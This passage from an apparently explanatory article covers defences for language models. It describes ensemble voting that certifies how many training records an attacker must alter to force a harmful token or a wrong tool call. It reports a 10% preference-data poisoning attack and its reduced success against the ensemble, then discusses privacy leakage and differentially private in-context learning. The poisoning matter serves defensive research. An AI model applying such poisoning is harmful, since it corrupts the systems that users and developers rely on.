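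Voting token by token is also slow, because no model can continue until all of them have voted. With 500 models on one GPU, a response took about 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. Voting on whole phrases requires fewer rounds, but small differences in wording split the vote, so "Heat to 60°C" and "heat it to 60°C" would count as different answers.

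### Certifying that a harmful answer cannot appear

Many changes to an answer are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many records an attacker must change to produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 20 models cast 13, 4 and 3 votes for three harmless tokens and none for the harmful one. An attacker can make the token with 4 votes win by changing five votes, but must change seven to make the harmful token win.

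To produce a complete harmful sentence, the attacker has to win the vote at every step. The number of records needed is therefore at least the maximum of the lower bounds for the individual steps. Ghitu and Wicker use the minimum, which is safe but conservative. Either way, the certificate covers only the listed sentence, and an attacker may be satisfied with a paraphrase.

Their strongest result is for short, structured outputs. They trained 500 models to choose which software tool to call, each on a separate part of a 50,000-example dataset. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time.

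Voting also helped against an attack too large for any certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 parts if spread evenly. In one test, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single OLMo model and 5.7% on the ensemble.

### Why privacy still adds up over tokens and queries

The minimum rule works because the attacker corrupts the data only once, so a corrupted demonstration controls only the same group's vote at every step. By contrast, someone trying to discover whether a demonstration was present can combine evidence from every token and every query.

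Suppose one demonstration raises the chance of a certain kind of token from 50% to 52.5%. A single token reveals almost nothing about whether the demonstration was present. But over 10,000 independent tokens, the expected count is 5,000 without the demonstration and 5,250 with it, a difference of five standard deviations. A vote without noise can reveal even more, because one demonstration may determine the answer with certainty when the vote is close, and an observer can look for queries where this happens.

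Adding noise once and reusing the result can keep the privacy loss from growing with each query. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) divide hundreds of examples with images into groups and record a model's internal activations for each group. They clip the activations, average them and add noise. The model answers later queries by using this noisy average in place of some of its own activations, without needing the private examples again. At ε = 1, it correctly answered about 50% of questions about photographs taken by blind people, compared with 55% without noise and 35% without examples.

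Everything after the noisy average is further computation on a private output, so the same guarantee covers any number of answers of any length. Suppose δ is negligible and ε = 1. An outcome that is defined over all those answers and occurs in 99% of clean runs then withstands three changes, but only one if the changes are replacements. A replacement can move a clipped vector by twice the threshold, which neither Ngong and colleagues' analysis nor DP-ICL's analysis of averaged response vectors accounts for.
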